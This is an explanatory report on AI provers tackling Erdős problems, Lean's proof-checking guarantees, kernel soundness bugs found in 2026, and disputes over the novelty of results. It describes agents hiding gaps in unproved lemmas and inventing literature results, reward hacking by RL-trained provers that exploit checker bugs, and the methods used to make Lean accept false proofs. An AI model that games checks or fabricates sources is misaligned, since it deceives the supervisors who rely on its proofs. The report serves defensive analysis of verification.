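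A small case shows why this helps. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. Below 243, the largest number in the first set is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and the largest in the second is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. Two such numbers add up to at most 206, and the next member of either set is 243, so no sum lies between 207 and 242. One gap is not enough, because a set can have many gaps and still have positive density. But powers of 3 and 4 come close to each other again and again, and the proof uses these near-coincidences to keep thinning out the set of sums until its lower density is zero.

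After four more rounds of edits, the model called AlphaProof again, and AlphaProof proved everything that was left within three minutes. The steps with printed times add up to about twenty minutes, but that total covers only the successful episode. A sample prompt for the same problem includes an earlier sketch with the opposite answer, True, in which a single `sorry` stands in for the proof that the density is positive.

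### Nine results from 353 attempts

The team ran the full-featured agent on all 353 Erdős statements that were in the Formal Conjectures repository in early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per problem. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%. Because the team tried every statement, they could not have picked easy targets, although problems that are easy to state in Lean are more likely to be in the repository.

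The nine results come from seven entries in Bloom's catalogue, because two parts of Problem 12 and two parts of Problem 741 are counted separately. Two of the nine results concern variants of the listed problems. One of these, the variant of Problem 26, is a generalization that Erdős did not pose himself.

Both parts of Problem 12 had been open since 1970. They ask how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent built its set from widely separated blocks, each running from some number P to at most 1.1P. Within a block, the sum of two larger members is more than twice the smallest of the three and less than three times it, so the smallest cannot divide the sum. To rule out divisibility between blocks, the agent controlled the remainders of their members and used sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers. These techniques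 were known, but combining them settled a question studied in several earlier papers.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Tsoukalas and colleagues then compared four designs on the nine solved problems: the basic loop, the loop with AlphaProof, the loop with the shared pool of sketches, and the full-featured agent with both. To their surprise, the basic loop solved all nine. On Problems 125 and 138, the full-featured agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the designs without a shared pool. On the other four problems in their main comparison, it cost about twice as much.

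The choice of language model mattered much more. When the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic loop with either of two smaller models, the loop solved none of the nine problems, even with 100 attempts at each. Giving one of the smaller models access to AlphaProof did not help. AlphaProof alone also solved none, with about 64 TPU-hours per problem, although the team ran it only as a tree search. It might have done better with the test-time reinforcement learning it used to earn its Olympiad points.

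The basic loop's nine out of nine is less impressive than it sounds, because all the designs attempted only problems that a closely related agent had already solved. High solve rates on these problems don't show how the designs would perform on the other 344, and nobody could have identified the nine in advance. The selection may also hide successes of the simpler designs, since the basic loop might have solved some problems that the full-featured agent missed. The team would have had to run it on all 353 to find out.

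The figure of "a few hundred dollars" per problem has a similar weakness, because it is the cost of a successful search and leaves out the 344 searches that found nothing. If, for illustration, every search had cost $300, the whole campaign would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved. The true figure could be higher, because a failed search runs until its budget is spent. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was a significant investment. The costs they plot also exclude AlphaProof's computing, about $60 per problem, though they report that including it would not change the comparison.

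### How the searches failed

The team read the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the unsolved problems. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the target theorem in slightly different words, and had left that lemma unproved, with a `sorry`. The rest of the file showed only that the theorem follows from an equivalent statement, though it could look like progress. The agent did this despite explicit instructions not to.

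In other sketches, the agent left a lemma unproved, claiming it was an established result from the literature. The team checked these lemmas and found that the agent had invented them. A reader who does not know the area well can miss such a gap in a prose proof that says "by a well-known theorem". Lean keeps the gap marked until someone fills it, so none of these sketches could pass for a proof.

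These flawed sketches were also the top-rated ones, which is less reassuring. The rating model was instructed to mark down circular arguments and gaps that hide the main idea, so it may have missed these faults, or the competing sketches may have been no better. Either way, the kernel protects only the final result. During the search, the agents direct their effort according to the ratings, so a persuasive but empty sketch can use up much of it.

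Unfinished sketches were sometimes useful. Mathematicians who worked with the team found that failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. Lean had already checked the completed steps, so they could go straight to the gaps.

### Other provers, and proofs that start as prose

Harmonic's Aristotle, which proved the easy version of Problem 124, is closer to AlphaProof in design. The paper *Aristotle* (2025) describes a tree search in which one model both suggests tactics and estimates how promising a proof state is. The search takes a block of Lean code and tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof, following an informal proof if it has one. For larger tasks, Aristotle combines this search with a separate reasoning process. Tsoukalas and colleagues count it among several systems that have done well on competition mathematics since AlphaProof, along with one from Axiom, the company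 behind AxiomProver.

A third approach is to find the proof in ordinary prose and formalize it later. Tsoukalas and colleagues observe that most research-level formal proofs written by AI began this way. For Problem 1196, people experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found a proof in prose, and Math Inc.'s agent Gauss then turned it into about 4,000 lines of Lean.

The second step can be a large job. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized the main theorems of two finished papers on Erdős problems, which took 258 lemmas and theorems and about 27,000 lines of Lean. Its developers report that Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. They were comparing a rival with their own system on a task that suits their system, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

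A model that starts in prose can use any result in the literature and any concept it can describe, whether or not Mathlib contains it. But a mistake may go unnoticed until an expert reads the proof or somebody tries to formalize it. If an agent works in Lean from the start, Lean rejects a faulty step within seconds. However, the agent works well only in areas where Mathlib is well developed, and the successes of AlphaProof Nexus are indeed concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization.

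General language models now do better than specialist provers on open problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only a compiler, solved nine problems, while AlphaProof's tree search solved none of them. General models now also call specialist provers as tools. Newer work such as *LEAP* (2026) builds a framework of agents around general models and has tried it on Erdős problems. The more elaborate version of AlphaProof Nexus was still cheaper on two hard problems, but Tsoukalas and colleagues expect that this advantage may shrink as the models improve. It is less clear whether the model should write in Lean from the start or begin in prose, because they did not run a prose-first system on the same 353 problems.

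## What the proof checker guarantees and how it has failed

AI systems that work in Lean from the start and those that begin in prose both end up producing a Lean file, and someone has to decide whether to trust it. Lean rarely accepts an invalid proof when the file's author was trying to write a valid one. But in the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make it accept false statements. One of these was used in a "disproof" of a famous conjecture, and the disproof passed two different proof checkers.

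### From source file to accepted theorem

When Lean processes a file, it first expands the source code, including notation and tactics, into a statement and a proof term in its core language. Other code in the file can change the result of this expansion. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives the example of a file that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is correct because 1 × 0 is 0, but Lean still displays a plus sign, and none of Lean's official tools at the time caught the trick. At this stage, anyone relying on the proof has to trust whoever wrote the file and the libraries it imports.

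The kernel then checks the proof term against the expanded statement. If it accepts the term, two blue check marks appear beside the theorem in the editor. According to Lean's manual, the check marks protect against honest mistakes, such as a buggy tactic or an unfinished proof. They don't cover the lemmas the theorem relies on, so they can appear even if one of those lemmas contains a `sorry`.

The check marks are also unreliable if something has interfered with Lean's records. Tactics and other programs inside a Lean file can do anything when they run, including adding a theorem to those records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by reading the stored results of a build and rechecking every proof with the kernel. However, it doesn't validate the format of the stored files, which a skilled attacker could still corrupt, so its users have to trust those files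 as well as the kernel.

Next, the mathematician lists the axioms that the proof depends on. Three are standard. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, the second supplies an element of any non-empty type, and the third makes related elements equal in a quotient. Any other name on the list needs an explanation, since it may come from a `sorry` or be an axiom that the author added.

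The list of axioms may also show that a proof relies on Lean's compiler. An author can have Lean compile a long calculation, run it as an ordinary program and accept the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler and on all library code that has a separate, faster version for compiled programs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows a proof of a few lines with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof used a text-handling function that gave different results under its logical definition and when compiled, and any statement could be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms included an extra entry for the compiled calculation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed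 the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

The command that lists axioms is ordinary software. Rute knew of two bugs that had made its output misleading, although lean4checker would have rejected the proof in each case.

Even after all these checks, the mathematician doesn't know that the theorem in the file is the one she asked for. She needs her own copy of the formal statement and a way to compare the two. (Whether her copy expresses the problem she had in mind is the separate matter of misformalization.)

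### An author optimized to pass

These checks developed among people who wanted to check their own proofs. Such a user has no reason to redefine addition, and if she triggers a bug by accident, she will probably notice that the result makes no sense. Lean's manual calls such a proof attempt "honest" and contrasts it with "malicious" code, written to mislead the user or exploit faults, a category in which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

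Developers train provers with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever passes the check. If one attempt in a million passes because of a bug, training reinforces exploiting the bug along with writing genuine proofs. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Rute stressed that it requires no devious plan. He mentioned developers who had been surprised to learn that `sorry` has synonyms, presumably after their models had found them.

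A milder case had just come to light when he wrote. Some proofs from DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used an ordinary tactic in a way that made Lean skip the theorem, so it never reached the kernel. Until then, people had believed that only special code placed before a theorem could do this. Running lean4checker alone would not have exposed the problem, because it checks the theorems in the records and does not detect that one is missing. In the same discussion, Chris Bailey, who writes a proof checker, found it interesting that the model had not learned to always use this trick, which guaranteed a pass.

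Bailey also noted that rechecking a whole project from the beginning suits a high-profile result but takes too long for a training loop, in which a model may submit many attempts. Developers are therefore likely to use a weaker check in training than on the final result, and the model could learn to exploit it. A stricter check at the end could reject the bad proofs, but it would not undo what the model had learned.

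### Comparator

Two volunteers had already written tools for checking submissions that might be hostile. One of them, who goes by GasStationManager, wrote SafeVerify. The *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a script that compares submitted code with a specification and guards against added axioms, buggy tactics and manipulated records. Mario Carneiro, another expert on proof checkers, reviewed it at Rute's request and noticed that it accepted any other files the submission imported without checking them. Rute wanted an official tool whose failures Lean's developers would treat as seriously as kernel bugs.

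Comparator, which the nonprofit behind Lean originally built for a series of AI mathematics competitions, does most of what he asked for. The user writes a challenge file of the kind Rute called for, and the AI system supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. A short configuration file names the theorem and the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the tool then works as follows:

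1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which they can write to almost nothing outside the project's build directory.
2. It exports the results to a simple format, because loading Lean's compiled files directly would give an attacker an opening.
3. It confirms that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
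5. It puts the whole exported solution through the kernel again, outside the sandbox, where none of the submission's own programs run.

Rute's proof that 1 + 0 = 0 would fail at step 3, because the plus sign has a different definition in the challenge. The short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail at step 4. DeepSeek's missing theorems would fail too, since Comparator looks up each theorem by name.

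This leaves fewer things to trust. The challenge file and the files it imports must be correct. The user must not have compiled the solution earlier on the same machine, since the solution could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must be secure, and Comparator's instructions already include a workaround for a known weakness in it. If the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, someone must review the solver's definition. Finally, the kernel must be correct.

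Lean's manual recommends Comparator only for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. This fits poorly with the manual's definition of malicious code. If that definition covers unreviewed AI proofs, anyone who lets an agent work unsupervised needs Comparator routinely.

### More than one kernel

The kernel enforces a fixed set of logical rules, so other programmers can write their own kernels from them. Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself. Comparator can check a proof with nanoda as well as the official kernel, although the sample configuration leaves this option off. With it on, the user only has to assume that at least one of the two kernels is correct.

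Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains why testing the official kernel is not enough. Soundness bugs are rare, and they tend to occur in cases where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, so nobody wrote a test. Someone writing a second kernel may think of those cases. Lean's developers (2026) point out that when independent kernels disagree about a proof, they expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

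To find such disagreements, Joachim Breitner set up the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many kernels on the same test proofs. In February 2026 Breitner counted five kernels, of which three were complete: the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. These three are not fully independent, because Carneiro adapted part of lean4lean from the official kernel's code.

### Six days in July

In December 2025, Rute called for people to battle-test Comparator so that it would be ready when needed, and it was tested seven months later.

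On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the kernel. The release notes credit Patrick Hulin with finding it, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that implies every other statement and can't be proved in a consistent system. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug added little to what attackers could do. Comparator was unaffected because it never runs the submission's programs alongside the kernel.

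Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in nearly a century. Kumar's Lean files, produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry`. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof.

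The proof relied on a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) reports that Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. They released it the same day in version 4.32.2, six days after the previous repair. The episode is no evidence either way about the conjecture, because the same bug would also have made the kernel accept a proof that the conjecture is true.

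This time an attacker could exploit the bug even through Comparator when it used only the official kernel. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, the faulty data survives the export and the second pass through the kernel. Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug in the part adapted from the official code.

Nanoda, which was written separately from the official kernel, did not have the kernel's bug. Its older version accepted the disproof because of a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developer had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The official kernel failed to inspect one expression in the proof. Nanoda did inspect it, but the expression in Kumar's files was exactly the kind that the older version wrongly accepted.

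Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, publishing the bug helped the model exploit checkers that users had not yet updated. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. An advisory on the security site Openwall (2026) complained that Lean had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. It also said that no stable version contained the fix, although Lean's release notes date version 4.32.2 to the day of Gopinathan's report.

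Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the false disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic. He noted that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and acknowledged that a new one could turn up the next day.

### More bugs in August and September

Lean's developers looked for related bugs, and the release notes for Lean 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list three more soundness faults and a possible fourth. One of the three could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an independent kernel such as nanoda.

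Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to attack the kernel, and reported three more bugs that made it possible to prove False. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, which fixed them on 14 September, two were in the kernel itself and one was in the software that manages its memory. An OpenAI agent then turned one of the kernel bugs into two distinct exploits. All three bugs require specially constructed input that ordinary Lean source code would not produce.

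The table shows what would still have stopped a false proof in the cases that matter most for checking untrusted work. It omits two of the August faults, neither of which affected Comparator.

| Date of repair | Fault in general terms | What still rejected a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on one kind of declaration | Comparator |
| 28 July | Missing check on nested data types | Up-to-date nanoda, but neither Comparator with the official kernel alone nor lean4lean |
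| 10 August | Mistake in recognizing which types are propositions | Nanoda |
| 14 September | Answers to comparisons depended on the order of earlier ones | Nanoda |
| 14 September | A test gave an answer where it should have rejected the input | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | A memory counter could overflow | Kernels that do not use Lean's own runtime software |

No single checker rejected every false proof. The fifth row is the most serious for anyone who relies on a second kernel, because the same false proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda. De Moura had taken some comfort from the Collatz case, in which an attacker needed two distinct bugs in two programs. In the fifth case, one false proof was enough, and a user who had turned on nanoda in Comparator would presumably have accepted it. Lean4lean, which had failed in July, probably would have rejected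 it.

### How much the guarantee is worth

De Moura describes the July fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. As far as anyone knows, the logical rules are still consistent, and the kernel had failed to enforce them in an unusual case, so the repairs did not affect ordinary mathematics. The repairs came quickly, and each fault could be triggered only by input built for that purpose. Normal source code could not trigger the July bug, for example, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the faulty expression. An attacker had to write a program that bypassed that stage and sent the declaration straight to the kernel.

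Lean's accounts of these repairs also mention no established theorem whose proof depended on one of the bugs. The Collatz disproof passed the checkers, but it never became an accepted result. This is reassuring about theorems that people formalized in the usual way, since they had no reason to write such programs. It is less reassuring about large collections of AI-written proofs. The only way to find out whether any of those depend on a bug is to run the repaired kernels on the old files, which the Openwall advisory urged organizations that use Lean for security-critical work to do.

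The speed of the repairs is also less reassuring than it seems, because users were exposed from the day the bug entered Lean, not just during the hour between Gopinathan's report and the fix. For the fault in the table's fourth row, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that official versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 all accepted the false proof. They also accepted it from exported data, so Comparator with the official kernel alone would presumably have accepted it too. Anyone who found the bug first and kept quiet could have exploited it until it was fixed.

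Lean's developers repaired eight soundness faults between 22 July and 14 September, counting one in the module system and one in the memory software. This was probably because AI models had made it much easier to look for existing faults, not because the kernel had become worse. The same models can help defenders, as they did in Selsam's case. Epoch AI expected wrongly accepted proofs to be exceedingly rare, but it had accidental failures in mind, and a low rate of those is a poor guide to how often a system that searches for faults will find one.

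A small kernel also depends on software outside it. Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean 4.34.0 won't build with older versions of GMP because their bugs could, in rare cases, make Lean accept false results. The same release limits the size of the numbers the kernel will compute, so that a short proof can't produce a number that takes up many gigabytes of memory.

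This weakens the promise that a supervisor can delegate a proof without trusting its author. She can still ignore how an agent found its proof if the agent writes ordinary tactics, or if she is confident that nothing in its training or instructions led it to exploit the checker. But if the agent can write any program and is rewarded when the check passes, she is relying on it not to find a fault before the kernel's developers do. So far, the evidence for this worry comes mainly from people who were looking for faults. DeepSeek's model did come across a gap while trying to prove theorems, but that gap was outside the kernel.

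The risk also depends on how much scrutiny the result attracts. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to draw experts, and they found the flaw in three days. A false lemma about an obscure integer sequence, in a batch of hundreds that nobody reads, would not get that scrutiny.

Some precautions take little effort. A user can reject submissions that contain their own tactics or other programs. This blocks the route needed to exploit the July bug, but it also excludes some legitimate proofs. She can run current versions of several kernels that share as little code as possible. She can also keep the challenge file and the exported proof and run them through each repaired kernel as it appears, so that a proof that passed only because of a fault will fail once that fault is fixed.

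## The disputed claims of 2025 and the problem of novelty

A proof can pass every kernel and answer exactly the question its author had in mind, yet add nothing to mathematics because someone published the same theorem decades ago. A Lean file can't establish that a result is new, because that depends on what others have already written. OpenAI's staff encountered this problem publicly in October 2025, in a dispute that did not involve Lean.

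### Ten problems in October 2025

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the Columbia mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems one evening that month. He and another mathematician, Mark Sellke, used GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, to look for published solutions to problems the catalogue listed as open.

eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the order of the posts that followed on X. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". It had just "solved" Problem 339, he said, by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had done this for ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. Finally Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science,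 announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bubeck, Sellke and Weil were all describing the same kind of work. Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks, and Sellke's "listed as open" accurately described the problems' status on a website. Weil's "previously unsolved" was false because the problems had already been solved.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

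In November, Sawhney and Sellke gave their own account in a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They say they found solutions to ten problems in the literature, and partial progress on ten others (one fewer than in the posts). They do not claim that GPT-5 solved any of the problems.

GPT-5's searches were still useful. Sawhney and Sellke write that mathematicians have wasted a good deal of effort on Erdős problems that already had answers. In the reply where he attacked the claim, Bloom also called the model's search ability "already useful and impressive enough". The catalogue listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October, and anyone planning to spend months on one of them would first want to know whether a solution already existed.

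Lean would not have prevented the mistake. If GPT-5 had also written formal proofs of the ten published results, the kernel would have accepted them, since the theorems are true. Weil's claim would have seemed more credible but would still have been wrong.

### The Christmas proof of Problem 333

The same thing happened two months later, this time with a proof that an AI model had written. Problem 333 is about how small a set can be if the sums of two of its members must cover given numbers. A set with k members has only about k²/2 such sums, so it needs at least on the order of √N members to produce every number up to N. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether far fewer would do if the sums only had to cover a given set of density zero. The answer is no for some such sets.

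When Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning, he wrote that, to the best of his and Price's knowledge, it was the first time a language model had fully autonomously solved an Erdős problem that people had not solved. A 1977 paper by Erdős and D. J. Newman undid this claim within hours. Erdős posed the problem after that paper, even though its theorem nearly solves it.

A user called KoishiChan pointed this out. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the correction came from their team, which knew of the 1977 paper because a Google DeepMind agent had found it earlier in December. One AI system's literature search therefore refuted the claim that another's proof was new. But the DeepMind team was withholding its results until it had checked them all, so Barreto and Price could not have seen what the agent had found. Barreto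 asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. According to Quanta Magazine, he wrote that he had "fallen for this twice now".

Problem 397 went a similar way. It concerns the central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose m things from 2m: 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. Are there only finitely many ways to multiply some of these together and get the same product as from a different selection? DeepMind's agent found an infinite family of such coincidences. One of them is

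20 × 70 × C(100, 50) = 6 × 924 × C(98, 49),

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 things from 100. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later arrived at the same family independently. Then someone noticed that it was essentially a question from the 2012 test that selects China's Olympiad team. On a forum for competition problems, one commenter had called it too easy.

### How people settled Problem 728

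On 4 January, Barreto had a better candidate, described in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026). The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, if a = 3, b = 2 and n = 4, then 3! × 2! = 12 divides 4! × 1! = 24, and the gap is 1.

The question was vague as posted. If a equals n, the two sides are equal and the gap is b, which can be as large as you like. Erdős and his co-authors presumably did not intend such cases, but the site did not specify what they wanted instead.

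On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument written by GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the site's forum concluded that the proof settled one reading of the problem, perhaps not the intended one, and counted it as a partial result. They then agreed on which version should count as the problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version and got the answer that it could. Aristotle finished a new formal proof on 6 January.

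For any ε between 0 and 1/2 and any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, the new theorem gives infinitely many examples in which a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n and the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The bounds on a and b exclude the trivial cases. Forum participants chose this final target after seeing the first proof but before anyone had the second proof.

Some participants also doubted that the AI systems had worked alone, because they thought the second proof relied on a person's mathematical observation. Barreto said he had not given the models any such observation. Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at UCLA, vouched for this, which helped settle the matter. "Autonomous" here means that no person supplied a mathematical idea, though people still picked the problem, decided what it meant and told the model to try again. The kernel can't show whether a proof was autonomous either,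 since a Lean file is equally valid whoever had the idea.

KoishiChan, who had a strong record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched the literature for an earlier solution to problem 728 and found none. Sothanaphan adds that one might still exist. He describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system acting autonomously.

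Comparing the proof with earlier work took more effort, because a Lean file is hard to read as mathematics. Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to turn the result into prose, checking it by hand. The argument depends on Kummer's theorem, by which the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. The proof shows that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once. Carl Pomerance had used the same theorem in a 2015 paper on similar questions. When forum participants asked him about 728, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. He then wrote up his result, which was very similar to the AI's.

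Pomerance's 2015 paper treated a gap of fixed size, while the new proof lets the gap grow with n, so the AI result went beyond his. But according to Feng and colleagues, Barreto himself stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that Tao considered the result a milestone but warned that it was more a sign of speed than of difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom say more generally that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

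### From 700 problems to four

The DeepMind agent that had found the 1977 paper is called Aletheia. It works in ordinary prose, not Lean, and includes an AI verifier that judges its own answers. From 2 to 9 December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran it on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Mathematicians reviewed the answers that the verifier let through:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
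| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The other 137 of the 200 answers were fundamentally flawed. Fifty were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem, usually because Aletheia had interpreted a technical term differently from how Bloom's site used it. The team had not given it the site's conventions. Of the remaining 13 answers, five were published solutions that Aletheia had found, and four were solutions it had worked out itself but that were already in the literature. Of the other four, two solved only part of a problem.

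A kernel in place of the human graders would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and passed the 63 correct ones, although only four of those were new answers to the intended questions. This comparison somewhat understates Lean's value, because a formal statement fixes the meaning of each term in advance, and good ones would have prevented many of the 50 misreadings. Lean would also have prevented an argument over Problem 1051, where four mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof and a fifth insisted that one step was not rigorous. But it would not have identified the nine known results as already known.

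The longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether the correct solutions addressed the intended problems and whether they were already in the literature. At one point the team thought nine of its results were new. That number kept falling as the team read more, then fell again when it showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after publication. Results were dropped only because they were found in the literature, never because of an error in a proof.

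Problem 935, about numbers whose prime factors are all repeated, was one of the results that lost their claim to novelty after the paper appeared. Wouter van Doorn noticed that the part Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in another entry, Problem 367. He had posted the same construction in a comment there on 20 November, less than two weeks before the run. The team checked Aletheia's logs and found that it had not opened that page. Its underlying model had also been trained too early to have seen the comment. The team reclassified the result as an independent rediscovery.

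Problem 1089 is more troubling. Its answer appears as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors did not seem to realize that Erdős had asked the question. The paper's sequel comes up many times in Aletheia's recorded reasoning, but the paper itself never does. Feng and colleagues suspect "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source. Searching the logs for the pages an agent opened cannot rule this out, because the model may have absorbed the result in training.

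The team judged that none of the four surviving results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They think it plausible that mathematicians had found all the apparently new solutions years ago and never bothered to publish them. That would also explain why AI results on these problems so often turn out to be redundant, which rarely happens with human work. A person who noticed such an easy answer might mention it only in a remark, or not publish it at all.

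Jiang and colleagues point out that the headline ratio of 13 in 700 is not a proof-success rate, because the 13 include existing papers that Aletheia found, and nobody had independently established that the 700 problems were open. Nobody graded the 488 answers that failed the AI verifier, so some of them may be correct.

### Tao's wiki

Tao set up a public wiki to keep track of AI work on the Erdős problems. It sorts full and partial results by how much people contributed and by what others had already published. Jiang and colleagues extracted these categories in 2026 (the counts are rounded):

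| Category | Human involvement | Comparable earlier literature | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | Nobody has identified any | About 60 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | Someone identified it afterwards | About 25 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | Known beforehand | Just under 40 |
| Human-AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | Well over 100 |

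"AI standalone" means only that nobody has identified comparable literature so far, so an entry can move to the second category at any time. Problem 281 did so almost immediately. In January 2026 Neel Somani got a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. KoishiChan then discovered that the answer follows quickly from a theorem by Rogers, and the wiki's editors moved the entry. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof differed from the earlier one, so it was a new proof of a known result, which a yes-or-no label for novelty could not have recorded.

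On the wiki, Tao warns that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that a core of them is very hard. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of what AI can do. He has also complained that successes go viral while people rarely publish failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI results on open problems well beyond Erdős's, similarly warns that its list is evidence of what people claim, not a definitive count of open problems that AI has solved.

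### Whether software can check novelty

AI systems are already good at part of this job. GPT-5 found ten solutions that Bloom had missed, and Aletheia found the one for Problem 333 before Barreto posted his proof. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, relied mainly on AI agents to check whether each problem was open. A re-review of an earlier version dropped one problem whose answer was already in the literature and moved four others out of the open list because someone had solved them in 2026.

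When a search succeeds, a mathematician can check the result by reading the paper to see whether its theorem answers the question. This check is needed because models sometimes get references wrong. Aletheia, for example, invented publication details for a paper on Problem 1105 that is still unpublished. But reading one paper is far less work than searching for it, just as running the kernel is less work than finding a proof.

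When a literature search finds no earlier proof, it produces no file that a reader can check to confirm that the theorem is new. The reader can only ask how thorough the search was, and several of these cases show how even a thorough search could fail. Rogers's theorem does not seem to be available online, and few papers cite it. The remark that answers Problem 1089 does not mention Erdős's question. The solution to Problem 397 was in a school competition. One of the two original proofs for Problem 591 never appeared in print. Some answers are special cases of general theorems, and the original papers never stated those cases.

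Software could compare statements in a library of formal theorems exactly, but that would not be enough to establish whether a result is new. Only a tiny proportion of research mathematics is in Lean, and even within a library the same fact can take many forms. To recognize that Erdős and Newman's theorem settles Problem 333, for example, someone has to extend a result on finite sets to infinite ones. A program that did this in general would have to prove theorems, not just match text, and two results could still be connected even if it failed to find the connection.

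Epoch AI (2026) uses dates instead. All 68 problems in its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark were open when it created the benchmark in August 2026, and every model it has evaluated has a knowledge cutoff before the first of them was solved, so no model could have memorized one of these recent solutions in training. A solution could still exist in an older paper that everyone overlooked, as it did for Problem 333.

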